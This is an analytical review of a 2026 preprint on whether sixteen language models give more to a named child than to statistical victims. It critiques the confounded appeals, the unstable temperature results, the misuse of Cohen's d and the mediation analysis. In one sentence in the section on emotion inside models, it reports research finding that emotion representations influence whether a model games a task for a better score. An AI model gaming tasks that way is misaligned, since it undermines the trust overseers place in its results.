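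This confusion can come from careful calculation as well as from a quick, emotional response. In his fourth study, Bartels asked students what rebate on a $100 jacket would be as attractive as $10 off a $20 calculator. A $10 saving is worth the same on either item, but 29% named a larger sum, most often $50. Bartels reports that many students in this study worked out their answers by cross-multiplying on the page. The word "equalize" in the instructions may have made the question look like a maths exercise.

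### What a fair test must hold fixed

To test the effect of the share alone, both options must save the same number of lives, and people must understand this. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told their students that the plane would serve 1,500 people in any camp, but 40% still thought that camp size affected the number saved. The costs must also match, because fixing one interchange sounds cheaper than reducing deaths across a country.

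Certainty covers both the chance that the rescue works and the chance that the victims would die without it. A water plane might be less likely to succeed in a crowded camp, so the question has to include the odds for each option. Severity includes what happens to everyone else. One of Bartels's scenarios offers a choice between saving 19 of 25 endangered songbirds in one place and 20 of 400 in another. A conservationist could reasonably worry about whether either flock would survive, and a preference for saving the 19 would then be weak evidence that the share saved affected the choice.

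The Pittsburgh intersection experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions because the project never changes. But people who read "2 of 4" learned that two other people had died at the same spot, which people who read "2 of 1,700" did not. The first group may have given the project a higher priority because the intersection sounded more dangerous. A stricter version would give everyone all three totals and vary only which one appears beside the two deaths.

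## Donation experiments that give language models a named or a statistical victim

Almost everything known about how language models treat named victims comes from the preprint Raiyan posted in April 2026. It reports ten experiments on sixteen models, with 51,955 usable answers. Experiment 1 compares donations to a named child with donations to millions of anonymous people. Experiments 2 to 6 test ways to strengthen or weaken the difference, and Experiment 7 varies the number of victims. The last three vary how much the model learns about a child, whether the child is alone or one of eight, and how far away the child lives.

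### The prompt and the two appeals

The prompt for Experiment 1 puts the model in the same situation as the 2007 campus donors. The model has just earned $5 for completing a survey and can donate any of it to Save the Children. It reads one of two appeals and writes a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5, then rates how upsetting and touching the situation is, and finally explains its choice. The donations are hypothetical, and Raiyan acknowledges that the amounts might reflect conventions of generous language rather than stable preferences.

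Both appeals stay close to the 2007 letters but omit the photograph. The statistical appeal repeats the figures for Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. The named appeal describes Rokia or one of four other children (Moussa, Amina, Ibrahim and Fatou), who differ in age, sex and country. This improves on the original because the result no longer depends on Rokia alone.

However, the two appeals differ in more than the name. The named appeal states that any money will go to Rokia, that her life "will be changed for the better", and that the charity will help to feed her and provide education and basic medical care. The statistical appeal describes only the need. A donor who cared only about results could therefore prefer Rokia, because her appeal describes how the money will help. The opening of the prompt does say that donations will go towards the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia,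 but this is much vaguer. It also contradicts the named appeal when the child lives in Mali or Niger, which are in West Africa.

The share explanation also applies here, because the named child is again a group of one. Small and colleagues list people's sensitivity to proportions as one of two factors behind the identifiable-victim effect. In the formula from the first section, a *b* of 0.02 would make one named child worth 38% more than one person out of 11 million, even if the name had no effect. Experiment 1 therefore can't separate the effect of identification from the effect of the share saved.

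Experiment 1 also varied the model's role. In some trials it had no role, in some it was told to be a study participant and to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would", and in some it was an adviser to a donor. The question also varied between what the model would give, what a typical person should give, and what it would advise. Comparing the trials with no role to those with the participant role would show whether models favour named victims by default or only when they imitate people, but Raiyan reports no results by role. Experiments 2 to 10 used only the participant role, so they don't allow this comparison either.

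### Results for each model

Across all models, the average gift was $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 to statistical victims, with a *d* of 0.223. The table below shows the averages for each model. The last two columns come from an appendix that separates answers at temperature 0 from those at 0.7.

| Model | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap | *d* | Gap at temperature 0 | Gap at temperature 0.7 |
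|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 | $0.17 | $2.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 | −$0.40 | $2.20 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | $4.29 | $3.40 | $0.89 | 1.00 | $1.20 | $0.80 |
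| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | $0.71 | 0.75 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B base (Meta) | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 | not given | $0.75 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | $5.00 | $4.90 | $0.10 | 0.30 | $0.40 | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
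| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 | $0.00 | −$0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 | −$0.20 | $0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 | $0.00 | −$0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B base (Meta) | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 | $0.75 | not given |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 | $0.40 | −$1.00 |

According to Raiyan's tests, the first eight models gave significantly more to the named child. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 gave significantly more to the statistical victims, and the other six showed no significant difference. One of those six, the base version of Llama 3 8B, often failed to answer in the required format, so its figures are unreliable.

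Five models gave the named child $5 every time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct, also gave the statistical victims $5 every time. Because of this complete ceiling effect, the results can't show whether these two models would favour Rokia if they had $50 to divide. Excluding them raises the pooled *d* to 0.265. Llama 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Granite reached the ceiling only for the named child, so the $5 maximum may have reduced the measured gap between their donations to the named and statistical victims.

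The most extreme results are the least stable. GPT-OSS-120B favoured the statistical victims at temperature 0 and the named child by $2.20 at temperature 0.7, while GPT-5.2 switched in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5, which has the highest *d* in the table, had only 35 trials, against 130 for most models, and its gap was 17 cents at temperature 0. No model favoured the statistical victims at both temperatures, but five models with full data favoured the named child at both: Llama 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4.

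When each model counts as one subject, the average gap is 30 cents (95% interval about −12 to 73 cents). Without the Llama base model that could barely answer, the average is 43 cents and the interval is about 7 to 78. So the evidence that models in general favour named victims is fairly weak, although several individual models seem to do so consistently.

### Half of the trials

The table covers only about half of the trials in Experiment 1 (1,823 of 3,726). Most models have exactly 130 trials in the appendix, which equals two appeals times five versions of each times thirteen runs. (The main text mentions three wordings per scenario, but the appendix describes five.) These trials can therefore include only one role and one form of the question, and Raiyan doesn't say which.

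The pooled *d* of 0.223 seems to come from the same half. Its *p*-value is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which fits 1,823 trials counted separately. With 3,726 trials, the same *d* would produce a *p*-value of around 10⁻¹¹. The appendix's averages for all 3,726 trials work out at $3.55 for the named child and $3.38 for the statistical victims, a gap of 17 cents and a *d* of about 0.13. For these averages to hold, gifts in the half missing from the table must have been about $3 for both appeals, with a gap of a few cents at most.

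Gifts of about $3 are also typical of Experiments 2 to 6, in which every model played a participant, so the missing half may consist of trials with that role. If it does, telling a model to answer like a person could have shrunk its preference for Rokia. One would expect the opposite if the preference only imitated human donors. But this is a guess, and the later experiments don't support a simple version of it, because the baseline conditions of Experiments 2, 4 and 6 all used the participant role and had gaps of 36, 16 and 17 cents.

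### Why Cohen's *d* misleads here

Another problem is that all 26 averages in the appendix for the thirteen models with full data are multiples of 20 cents. At temperature 0.7, each of these models gave 50 whole-dollar answers to each appeal, ten for each of the five versions, so an average could be any multiple of two cents. Multiples of 20 cents are what one would see if each version of the appeal got the same answer all ten times.

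The models may have been that consistent, or some software between the experimenter and the model may have stored the first answer and returned it nine more times. The published averages aren't enough to tell which happened, but stored answers would explain the reversals between temperatures. GPT-OSS-120B gave the named child $5 in all 50 trials at temperature 0.7. If it was really that likely to answer $5, it should have done the same at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word, but its average there was $3.80. A swing of this size would be less surprising if the 50 trials were five random answers, each repeated ten times.

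Ten identical answers to one prompt carry little more information than one. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5.2's averages and its *d* of −1.57 are exactly what one gets if it gave $3 to each of the five named children, and $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5 to the five versions of the statistical appeal. A *t*-test on those ten amounts gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, while a test that counts all 100 trials as independent gives a far smaller one. Raiyan describes repeated runs as replicates, but the *p*-values for individual models closely match calculations that count every run as independent, so the word "significant" deserves less weight than usual.

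Cohen's *d* behaves badly with answers like these. Suppose that a model gives the same amount to every version of both appeals, except that one of the five named children gets *x* dollars more. The gap between the averages is 0.2*x*. With three runs per version, as at temperature 0, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.293*x*, so

$$d = \frac{0.2x}{0.293x} \approx 0.68$$

whatever *x* is. This happened four times at temperature 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Granite and DeepSeek V3 each have a *d* of 0.683 and a gap of 40 cents, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a *d* of −0.683 and a gap of 20 cents. In the first three, one version of an appeal got an amount $2 away from the rest. In Claude's case, one named child got $2 while the other four, and every version of the statistical appeal, got $3. The "inverted" effect that Raiyan reports for Claude rests on this one answer, since the gap was zero at temperature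 0.7.

The two versions of Llama 3 70B show the same weakness on a larger scale. The instruction-tuned version has a *d* of 1.38 and the base version 0.47, which Raiyan treats as direct support for the idea that training on human preferences strengthens the effect. But the gaps in dollars are similar, at 99 cents for the instruction-tuned version and 86 cents for the base version. The instruction-tuned version's *d* is nearly three times as large mainly because its answers varied less. Its true gap might be larger than 99 cents, since its named gifts were all at the $5 ceiling, but the *d* values aren't evidence of that.

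In a donation study with people, the standard deviation reflects how much donors differ from one another and is about $2 on a $5 scale. For a single model, it mostly reflects how much the answer changes with the wording of the appeal. In Raiyan's pooled figures, it also reflects differences between companies' models and is about $1.20. Dividing effects by these standard deviations therefore puts people and models on different scales.

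Raiyan concludes from the *d* values that the effect in models is about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found in people. As a share of the money, however, the average model's gap is close to the average person's. Raiyan's pooled gap is 5%, or 3% counting all the trials of Experiment 1, and Lee and Feeley's estimate translates to about 4%. GPT-OSS-120B's overall gap is 32%, about the same as among the campus donors of 2007.

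Effect sizes are often inflated when language models replace human participants. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but their effect sizes were consistently larger than the human ones. A large effect size (*d*) from a model is therefore weak evidence that it feels more strongly about a victim than people do, or even that its donations change by more.

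### Whether reasoning models reverse the effect

Raiyan concludes that models built for reasoning reverse the effect and give more to statistical victims. The main evidence is DeepSeek R1, the only model labeled as a reasoning model in the paper's list. It gave the named child 30 cents less than it gave statistical victims, while DeepSeek V3, which was not trained to reason at length, gave the named child 71 cents more. The comparison is useful because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. But R1's reversal appears only at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0, it gave both kinds of victim $2.80.

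Other models in the table also reason before they answer, and most of them favoured the named child. Of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS reasoning models, the larger has the second-highest *d* in the study, and the smaller showed no clear difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the named child 87 cents more, and Grok 4 gave 40 cents more. The other two models that Raiyan counts as reversing the effect are GPT-5.2, whose effect changes direction with temperature, and Claude Opus 4.6, whose result depends on a single version of the appeal.

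So the table suggests that DeepSeek's reasoning training may have reduced or removed the preference that V3 has, but it doesn't support a general rule about reasoning models. Testing this properly would require running one model with reasoning on and off, and using many more than five versions of each appeal.

### One child or eight

Experiment 8 removes the two main differences between the appeals in Experiment 1. The $5 now goes towards medical treatment for children with severe malnutrition and a treatable illness. One version mentions only "a child" at a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa. In the fullest version, the child is named Rokia. She has brown eyes and two small braids, used to play with her younger brother, and now weighs only 28 pounds. Both versions describe one child, so the share saved is the same, and neither promises that the gift will work.

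The models gave an average of $3.33 to the unidentified child and about $3.60 to Rokia (*d* = 0.25). This is probably the best evidence that identification itself affects the models, at least when they play a participant. It isn't a pure test, because the models also learn Rokia's age, sex and weight, and her weight indicates how ill she is.

Other prompts described eight children. The next table sets the models' averages beside the two human experiments that used the same design.

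| Who gave | One child, not identified | One child, identified | Eight children, not identified | Eight children, identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov's students (original currency) | 36 | 53 | 45 | 30 |
| Majumder and colleagues' online sample | $2.85 | $2.75 | $2.70 | $2.72 |
| Sixteen language models | $3.33 | $3.60 | $3.13 | $3.59 |

The models showed the reverse of the singularity effect. Identification raised the average donation by about 26 cents for one child and 46 cents for eight (*d* of 0.38). With full descriptions, the averages for one child and eight were almost identical, at $3.598 and $3.594. Without descriptions, the average was 20 cents lower for eight children than for one.

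Kogut and Ritov's students gave less to eight children than to one, but only when the children were identified. The models gave less to eight only when the children were unidentified. If the models had simply absorbed the human pattern from psychology papers in their training data, they would more likely have reproduced the famous result. Their averages look more like those of the large replication, in which people gave almost the same amount in every condition, although identification did have some effect on the models.

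Raiyan calls the equal gifts "perfect quantity neglect" and concludes that a full story overrides any sensitivity to numbers. This may go too far, because the prompt doesn't give a total cost. In Majumder and colleagues' study, the same $500,000 would save either one child or all eight, so a dollar did more good in the second case. Raiyan tells the models only that the children may die unless "adequate funding" arrives. Treating eight children presumably costs about eight times as much as treating one, so $5 would buy the same amount of treatment either way and equal gifts would make sense. The $5 limit also matters, because models that give the full amount to one child can't give more to eight.

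### How much detail it takes

If identification raises donations, they should increase as the description of the child becomes more detailed. Experiment 9 tested this with six descriptions of a single child. The first gave no details, and the next four added an age, a sex, a name and a location, one at a time. The last was the full story with the braids and the younger brother. The share saved stayed the same throughout because there was always one child.

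Average gifts rose and fell as the victim's description became more detailed. Adding the age ("a 7-year-old child") raised the average by 38 cents, the largest step in the experiment. Adding the sex, name and location then brought it down to a low of $3.27 for "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali". The full story raised it to $3.62, close to its earlier peak. A straight line through the six levels of detail explains 0.02% of the variation in gifts.

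Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes the child seem more like a data point than a person. The experiment doesn't test this idea directly, and there are simpler explanations. The least detailed description is "a person in need" in the main text but "a child" in the appendix. If the models read the main text's wording, the large first increase in donations may only show that they give more to children than to adults. The location may lower donations because it places the child far from an assumed American donor.

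The result fits poorly with a simple account of the identifiable-victim effect. Schelling contrasted a particular person with a statistic, and a name is the most direct way to make someone particular. In this experiment, however, a name alone did not increase gifts. The full story did, but it also described the child's condition, so the increase may have been a response to how sick she was.

### Near and distant children

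In Experiment 10, the named child was Emily from rural Appalachia, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali. Other prompts described statistical victims in the same places. On average, the models gave Emily $4.08 and Rokia $3.80. Gifts to the statistical victims barely changed with distance, falling from $2.88 in Appalachia to $2.80 in Mali.

The preference for near children varied across models. Raiyan attributes it largely to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to near victims and $2.76 to distant ones, while the instruction-tuned Llama models gave everyone $5. If those two averages are for named children, GPT-OSS-20B accounts for only about 11 of the 28 cents. The descriptions may also hide part of the preference, because Rokia, who got the least, seems to be in the worst condition. All three girls are seven, but Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28.

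The gap in donations between named and statistical victims averages about $1.08 here, or 22% of the money, compared with 17 to 27 cents in Experiment 1. The effect size (*d*) is 1.26 for near victims and 0.99 for distant ones. Raiyan takes this as a sign that identification matters far more than distance, but the appeals differ from each other even more than in Experiment 1.

The prompt gives the model the option to donate towards "the medical treatment described below". Emily's appeal describes a girl in hospital whose family can't pay and whose life is in danger. The statistical appeal for Appalachia gives a child poverty rate and a figure of 50,000 children facing serious, treatable illnesses. It doesn't describe a treatment to fund or mention that any of the children will die without help. A test of the identifiable-victim effect requires both kinds of victim to have the same need, and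 the needs in these appeals differ. A model could give Emily an extra dollar just because her case is more urgent and her appeal fits the prompt better.

### What other studies add

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated these experiments or published a similar comparison for models released since April. The nearest recent work, *FairFund-Bench* (2026), instead tests which people models treat as deserving when they rate or rank several requests for aid, or divide money among them. The size of the dollar gap depended on the prompt's wording. The median model gave $165 more to people whose hardship had structural causes than to people who had caused their own. This difference rose to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most from the money, and to $381 when it asked who was most deserving. The order of the models changed less, which suggests that comparisons between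 models are more reliable than the size of any one gap.

*BAIT* (2026) tests whether models can find the triggers of cognitive biases, including the identifiable-victim effect, in news stories. Its definition of this effect requires that a named person's story dominates and that the wider figures are missing or played down. Rokia's appeal fits this definition well. A high score wouldn't show that a model is free of the effect, because a model that can spot the trigger in a news story might still give more to Rokia than to statistical victims.

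Raiyan's project page lists the paper as under review and links to the code and data. With those, anyone could separate the results by role and check whether the ten runs at temperature 0.7 produced ten different answers. Correcting the appeals would require a new experiment. The simplest version would promise the same help in every prompt, keep the number of children and the severity of their illness constant, and change only whether the child has a name.

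## What strengthens or removes the models' preference for named victims

In Experiments 2 to 6, Raiyan kept the two appeals from Experiment 1 and changed other parts of the prompt. The appeals differ in more than the name, so the gap between named and statistical victims is hard to interpret in any single condition. But if the gap grows or shrinks when only the rest of the prompt changes, the change is evidence about what influences it.

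The table shows the average gifts. Raiyan doesn't print all of them, but the missing ones can be calculated from his overall averages and the differences he reports. Rounding changes some of the differences by a cent.

| Addition to the prompt | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Experiment 2) | $2.98 | $2.63 | $0.36 |
| Nothing (Experiment 4) | $2.94 | $2.78 | $0.16 |
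| Nothing (Experiment 6) | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Standard reasoning instruction | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| Empathetic reasoning instruction | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| Utilitarian reasoning instruction | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |
| Lesson about the effect | $2.98 | $2.45 | $0.54 |
| Arithmetic questions | $2.84 | about $2.76 | about $0.08 |
| Questions about feelings | $3.35 | about $2.86 | about $0.49 |

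The first three rows should come from the same prompt, yet the gap in Experiment 2 is about twice as large as in the other two. Gifts to the named child hardly differ between these rows, so the discrepancy comes from gifts to the statistical victims. Since the gap can apparently vary by 20 cents without any intended change in the prompt, comparisons within an experiment are much more reliable than comparisons between experiments. The published *p*-values don't reflect this uncertainty.

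### Training

Raiyan argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that human raters prefer, strengthens the preference for named victims. His main evidence is that *d* was 0.47 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 for the instruction-tuned version, although the gap in dollars between the named child and the statistical victims was similar in both. The two versions differed more clearly in overall generosity. The instruction-tuned version gave $1.89 more than the base version to the named child and $1.76 more to the statistical victims.

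Even a clear difference in the gap wouldn't establish that human feedback caused it, because the two versions can also differ in their training data and other parts of their later training. The smaller Llama pair doesn't provide clear evidence either, since one version's figures are unreliable and the other's are all at the ceiling. Raiyan also cites the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, but those models differ in size, and there is no evidence that the larger one had more training on human preferences.

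A larger comparison of models before and after this later training uses a different kind of choice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. In one question, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B chose the person or animal in 28% of responses, and the fully trained version did so in 32%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 33% and 37%. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

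The explanations changed much more. Li and colleagues examined 305 matched pairs of responses in which both versions chose the person or animal. The base models justified 44% of these choices with a general rule, such as putting living beings before property, compared with 83% for the fully trained models. Nobody in these questions is a statistical victim, so the result doesn't directly apply to the choices about Rokia. But the protective preference here existed before the later training, which mostly changed how the models explained it. The similar dollar gaps in the two versions of Llama 3 70B could have the same explanation.

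### Reasoning before the gift

Experiment 6 tested three versions of an instruction to think step by step. The standard version told models to consider the situation, the impact of their donation, how many people it could help, and the most effective use of charitable dollars. The empathetic version directed them to the victims' feelings, daily lives and suffering. The utilitarian version directed them to lives saved per dollar, the value of an additional donation, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

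The models' preference for named victims (*d*) was 0.15 with no instruction, 0.41 with the standard instruction, 0.28 with the empathetic one, and −0.05 with the utilitarian one, which was not significantly different from zero. The standard instruction raised gifts to named victims by 26 cents and left gifts to statistical victims almost unchanged. This is surprising because the instruction tells models to think about numbers and effectiveness, and human donors in 2007 gave less to Rokia, a named victim, when they deliberated. Raiyan had expected the instruction to make the models less generous to named victims.

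The utilitarian instruction closed the gap without making the models less generous to Rokia, the named child. Gifts to her rose by 15 cents, while gifts to the statistical victims rose by 40 cents, to $3.23. The empathetic instruction raised gifts to the statistical victims almost as much, to $3.22. The two instructions differed mainly in their effect on gifts to Rokia, who received 36 cents more when the models had to think about feelings.

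Results varied widely between models. With the standard instruction, *d* was 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct and −1.10 for GPT-OSS-20B, while Granite showed no difference. Llama's figure is so large mostly because its donations to named children hardly varied, with nearly every child getting $5. The published test of whether the instructions changed the gap covers only about 7,200 of the experiment's 8,238 trials, and Raiyan doesn't explain why.

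Raiyan proposes that step-by-step reasoning strengthens the preference because each sympathetic sentence the model writes about Rokia makes another more likely, which leads to a larger gift. He did not test this explanation and says that doing so would require examining the reasoning itself.

Another, less emotional explanation is that a model reasoning about the impact of its donation can find that information in Rokia's appeal but not in the statistical one, which describes only the need. The utilitarian instruction focuses on lives saved, which draws attention to the figures in the statistical appeal instead.

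It is unclear how many models reasoned before choosing an amount. The prompt includes an instruction to think before answering, but it also requires the donation on the first line and a brief explanation on the last. A model that follows this format chooses its donation before it writes any reasoning. Some models, such as DeepSeek R1, can reason in a separate stage before the reply. For the others, Experiment 6 may partly measure how they respond to phrases such as "the suffering they endure" in the instruction.

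### Editing the reasoning itself

Li and colleagues tested whether sentences in a model's reasoning change its choice. They kept the beginning of the model's reasoning fixed and inserted one of three sentences of equal length. One was neutral, one said that protecting a living being should take priority over protecting property, and one restated that the living being faced little risk and the object faced immediate damage. The model then continued reasoning and made its choice.

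They also tried the opposite edit, replacing a model's own claim about the priority of living beings with a neutral sentence. The table shows how often each model then chose the person or animal.

| Model | Neutral sentence inserted | Priority claim inserted | Factual reminder inserted | Own priority claim kept | Own priority claim replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32% | 60% | 33% | 63% | 52% |
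| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 58% | 40% | 62% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57% | 86% | 52% | 83% | 68% |
| dots3-note-prev | 18% | 56% | 14% | 52% | 43% |

Inserting the priority claim raised the share by 19 to 38 percentage points, while the factual reminder barely changed it. This comparison is a little unfair, because the priority claim is almost an instruction about what to choose and the reminder only describes the risks. Replacing claims that the models had written themselves lowered the share, which is more convincing evidence. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning did not have the same effect, so the drop isn't just a result of disturbing the text. For dots3-note-prev, however, the drop can't be distinguished from zero.

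These results make part of Raiyan's account more plausible, because they show that what a model writes before deciding can change its decision. But the sentences state a rule and aren't emotional, and nobody appears to have made the same edits to reasoning about Rokia.

More reasoning can move models in opposite directions. Li and colleagues used eight scenes picked because models often chose the person or animal. They first asked about the risks, then counted how often a model that had judged them correctly still made that choice. Greater reasoning effort cut the rate from 26% to 4% for Kimi K3 and from 40% to 11% for MiniMax M3. Turning reasoning on raised it from 23% to 58% for Qwen3.5-27B. Raiyan's average for the standard instruction could also hide opposite effects in different models.

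### Teaching models about the effect

In Experiment 2, half of the prompts included the lesson from the 2007 study, with Baby Jessica as the example. The lesson had roughly halved people's gifts to Rokia and left their gifts to statistical victims almost unchanged. The models instead gave the same amount to the named child and 18 cents less to statistical victims, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception and gave less to the named child after the lesson.

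Raiyan says that this closely replicates the human result. In both cases the lesson reduced generosity and helped no one, but it closed the gap for people and widened it for models. The gap may have widened because the lesson says that statistics seldom evoke strong reactions, and a model playing a typical participant could take this as a description of how to behave.

The widening is about as large as the unexplained difference between the baselines, so it needs replication. Experiment 3 is a partial check, because one of its three versions uses almost the same lesson. That version had a *d* of 0.35, or roughly 37 cents, much less than the 54 cents in Experiment 2. Another version, which emphasized the weak response to statistics, had a *d* of 0.30.

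The remaining version of Experiment 3 called the preference irrational and told models to be consistent and to give where they could do the most good. It had a *d* of 0.27. The three versions did not differ significantly, and there was no ordinary prompt to compare them with because all three discussed the effect. We therefore can't tell whether the direct instruction reduced the gap at all. A model could also follow the instruction and still prefer Rokia, since hers is the only appeal that describes the good a donation will do.

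Raiyan describes a "bias blind spot" because 94.5% of the models could supposedly identify and define the effect. With only sixteen models, this figure must refer to replies. The question was also easy, because it named the identifiable-victim effect and asked whether the model was aware of it and whether that had influenced its answer. If this question was in the original prompt, as the reply format suggests, even models that weren't given the lesson read about the effect before choosing. That might explain the unusually large gap in Experiment 2's baseline, but Raiyan doesn't report enough detail to check.

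Models find it harder to recognise the effect in real writing than to recognise its name. For *BAIT*, annotators searched 50 news articles for nine triggers of cognitive bias and found the identifiable-victim effect in 20 passages across seven articles. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then tried to find the same passages after seeing ten annotated articles. They averaged 0.09 for this effect on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. They did better at deciding whether an article contained the effect, averaging about 0.4.

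Human annotators also disagreed about where the effect appeared, scoring 0.55 against each other, though on a more forgiving measure that compares individual words. The models were at a further disadvantage because the one-line definition in their prompt left out the codebook's condition that the wider figures are missing or played down. The exact scores mean little with only seven relevant articles, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model that knows the term can spot the effect in an appeal.

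### Arithmetic and feelings

In Experiment 5, five questions came before the appeal. In some prompts the questions were arithmetic problems, and in others they asked for one-word feelings about a baby, a sunset, home, a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one.

The named child received $3.35 after the questions about feelings and $2.84 after the arithmetic, a difference of 51 cents. Gifts to the statistical victims differed by only about 10 cents. As in the human experiment, every group answered one set of questions or the other, so there was no control group. However, the unaltered prompts in the other experiments produced gifts of $2.94 to $3.00 to the named child. Compared with these, the questions about feelings raised gifts by at least 35 cents and the arithmetic lowered them by at most 16 cents.

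Among the people tested in 2007, the arithmetic seemed to cause most of the gap between the two conditions, so the models' similar gap probably arose in a different way. It is also unclear whether the models did the exercises, because the required reply had no place for the answers. Words such as "baby" and "loved one" in the prompt might have been enough to change how much the models gave.

### Both causes in one prompt

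When people in Kogut and Ritov's experiments had to choose between one identified child and a group, they favoured the group. Raiyan tested whether models also lose their preference for a named child when the child and a larger cause appear together. In Experiment 4, models could divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis affecting millions, and themselves. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47, gave the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31.

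Rokia received about two-thirds of the donated money. The $1.19 gap between the two causes is far larger than the 16-cent gap when the appeals appeared in separate prompts. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a model can give $3 to each cause in separate prompts but not from a single $5. Even so, presenting both causes together didn't remove the preference.

The three averages add up to $5.06, although the prompt required each answer to total exactly $5. Raiyan attributes this to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent can add at most a cent and a half, so some answers probably broke the rule. The prompt also listed Rokia first, and Raiyan doesn't report a version with the order reversed, so the split may partly reflect a preference for whichever option comes first.

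### Reported distress and emotion inside models

Kogut and Ritov suggested that people give more to a single identified victim because that victim causes them more distress. In Experiment 8, Raiyan looked for a similar pattern with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of identification on gifts into two parts:

$$c = c' + ab$$

Here *c* is the total effect of identification on the gift, *a* is the effect of identification on a rating such as distress, and *b* is the relationship between that rating and the gift when identification is held fixed. The product *ab* is the part of the total effect that runs through the rating, and *c′* is the remainder. With two ratings, each has its own *ab*. The total effect was 0.41, of which 0.111 ran through reported distress and 0.024 through reported empathy, together about a third of the total.

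This calculation can tell us about causes only if the distress comes before the gift, but the models wrote the donation first and the ratings afterwards. Each part of a language model's reply depends on what it has already written, so giving $5 may lead a model to report a lot of distress. The numbers would then look the same even if distress had no influence on the gift.

Differences between models could create the same pattern. If the models that give the most also tend to use the top of the rating scale, ratings and gifts will be correlated across the dataset, even if neither affects the other within any one model. Raiyan doesn't report correcting the mediation analysis for this. He also finds that the path through distress was stronger for a single child than for eight, but identification raised gifts more for the eight. Distress therefore can't easily explain why the effect was larger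 for the group.

Research on models' internal workings does not rely on their self-reports. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Raiyan, these include fear, distress and calm, and they influence the model's behavior, including whether it games a task to get a better score. In its plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such representations may arise because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits.

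The Anthropic research makes it possible that something like distress affects a model's gifts, but it did not test named victims. To support Raiyan's account, a study would have to show that Rokia's appeal activates a distress representation more strongly than the statistics do, and that suppressing this representation reduces the gap in donations. Even those results might not reveal anything about human donors. In a comment on the research, Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in biological brains.

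*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for internal features connected to giving. When asked to divide money with another player, a model gave away 49.1% if told to be generous and 22.1% if told to be selfish. The researchers used this contrast to identify features involved in altruistic choices, then tested whether those features influenced behaviour. The experiment measured how much the model gave overall. The identifiable-victim effect is a difference in giving between recipients, so a feature that raises every gift equally would leave the gap between Rokia and the statistical victims unchanged.

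### The recommended remedies

Raiyan's summary table lists five ways of changing the effect, with its size (*d*) before and after each. The entries for utilitarian and empathetic reasoning match the results of Experiment 6, but the other three are misleading.

The table lists the effect as falling from 0.35 to 0.19 after teaching, but the text reports that the gap widened. The 0.19 seems to be the size of the drop in gifts to statistical victims after the lesson. The average gifts imply that the effect rose to a *d* of about 0.56.

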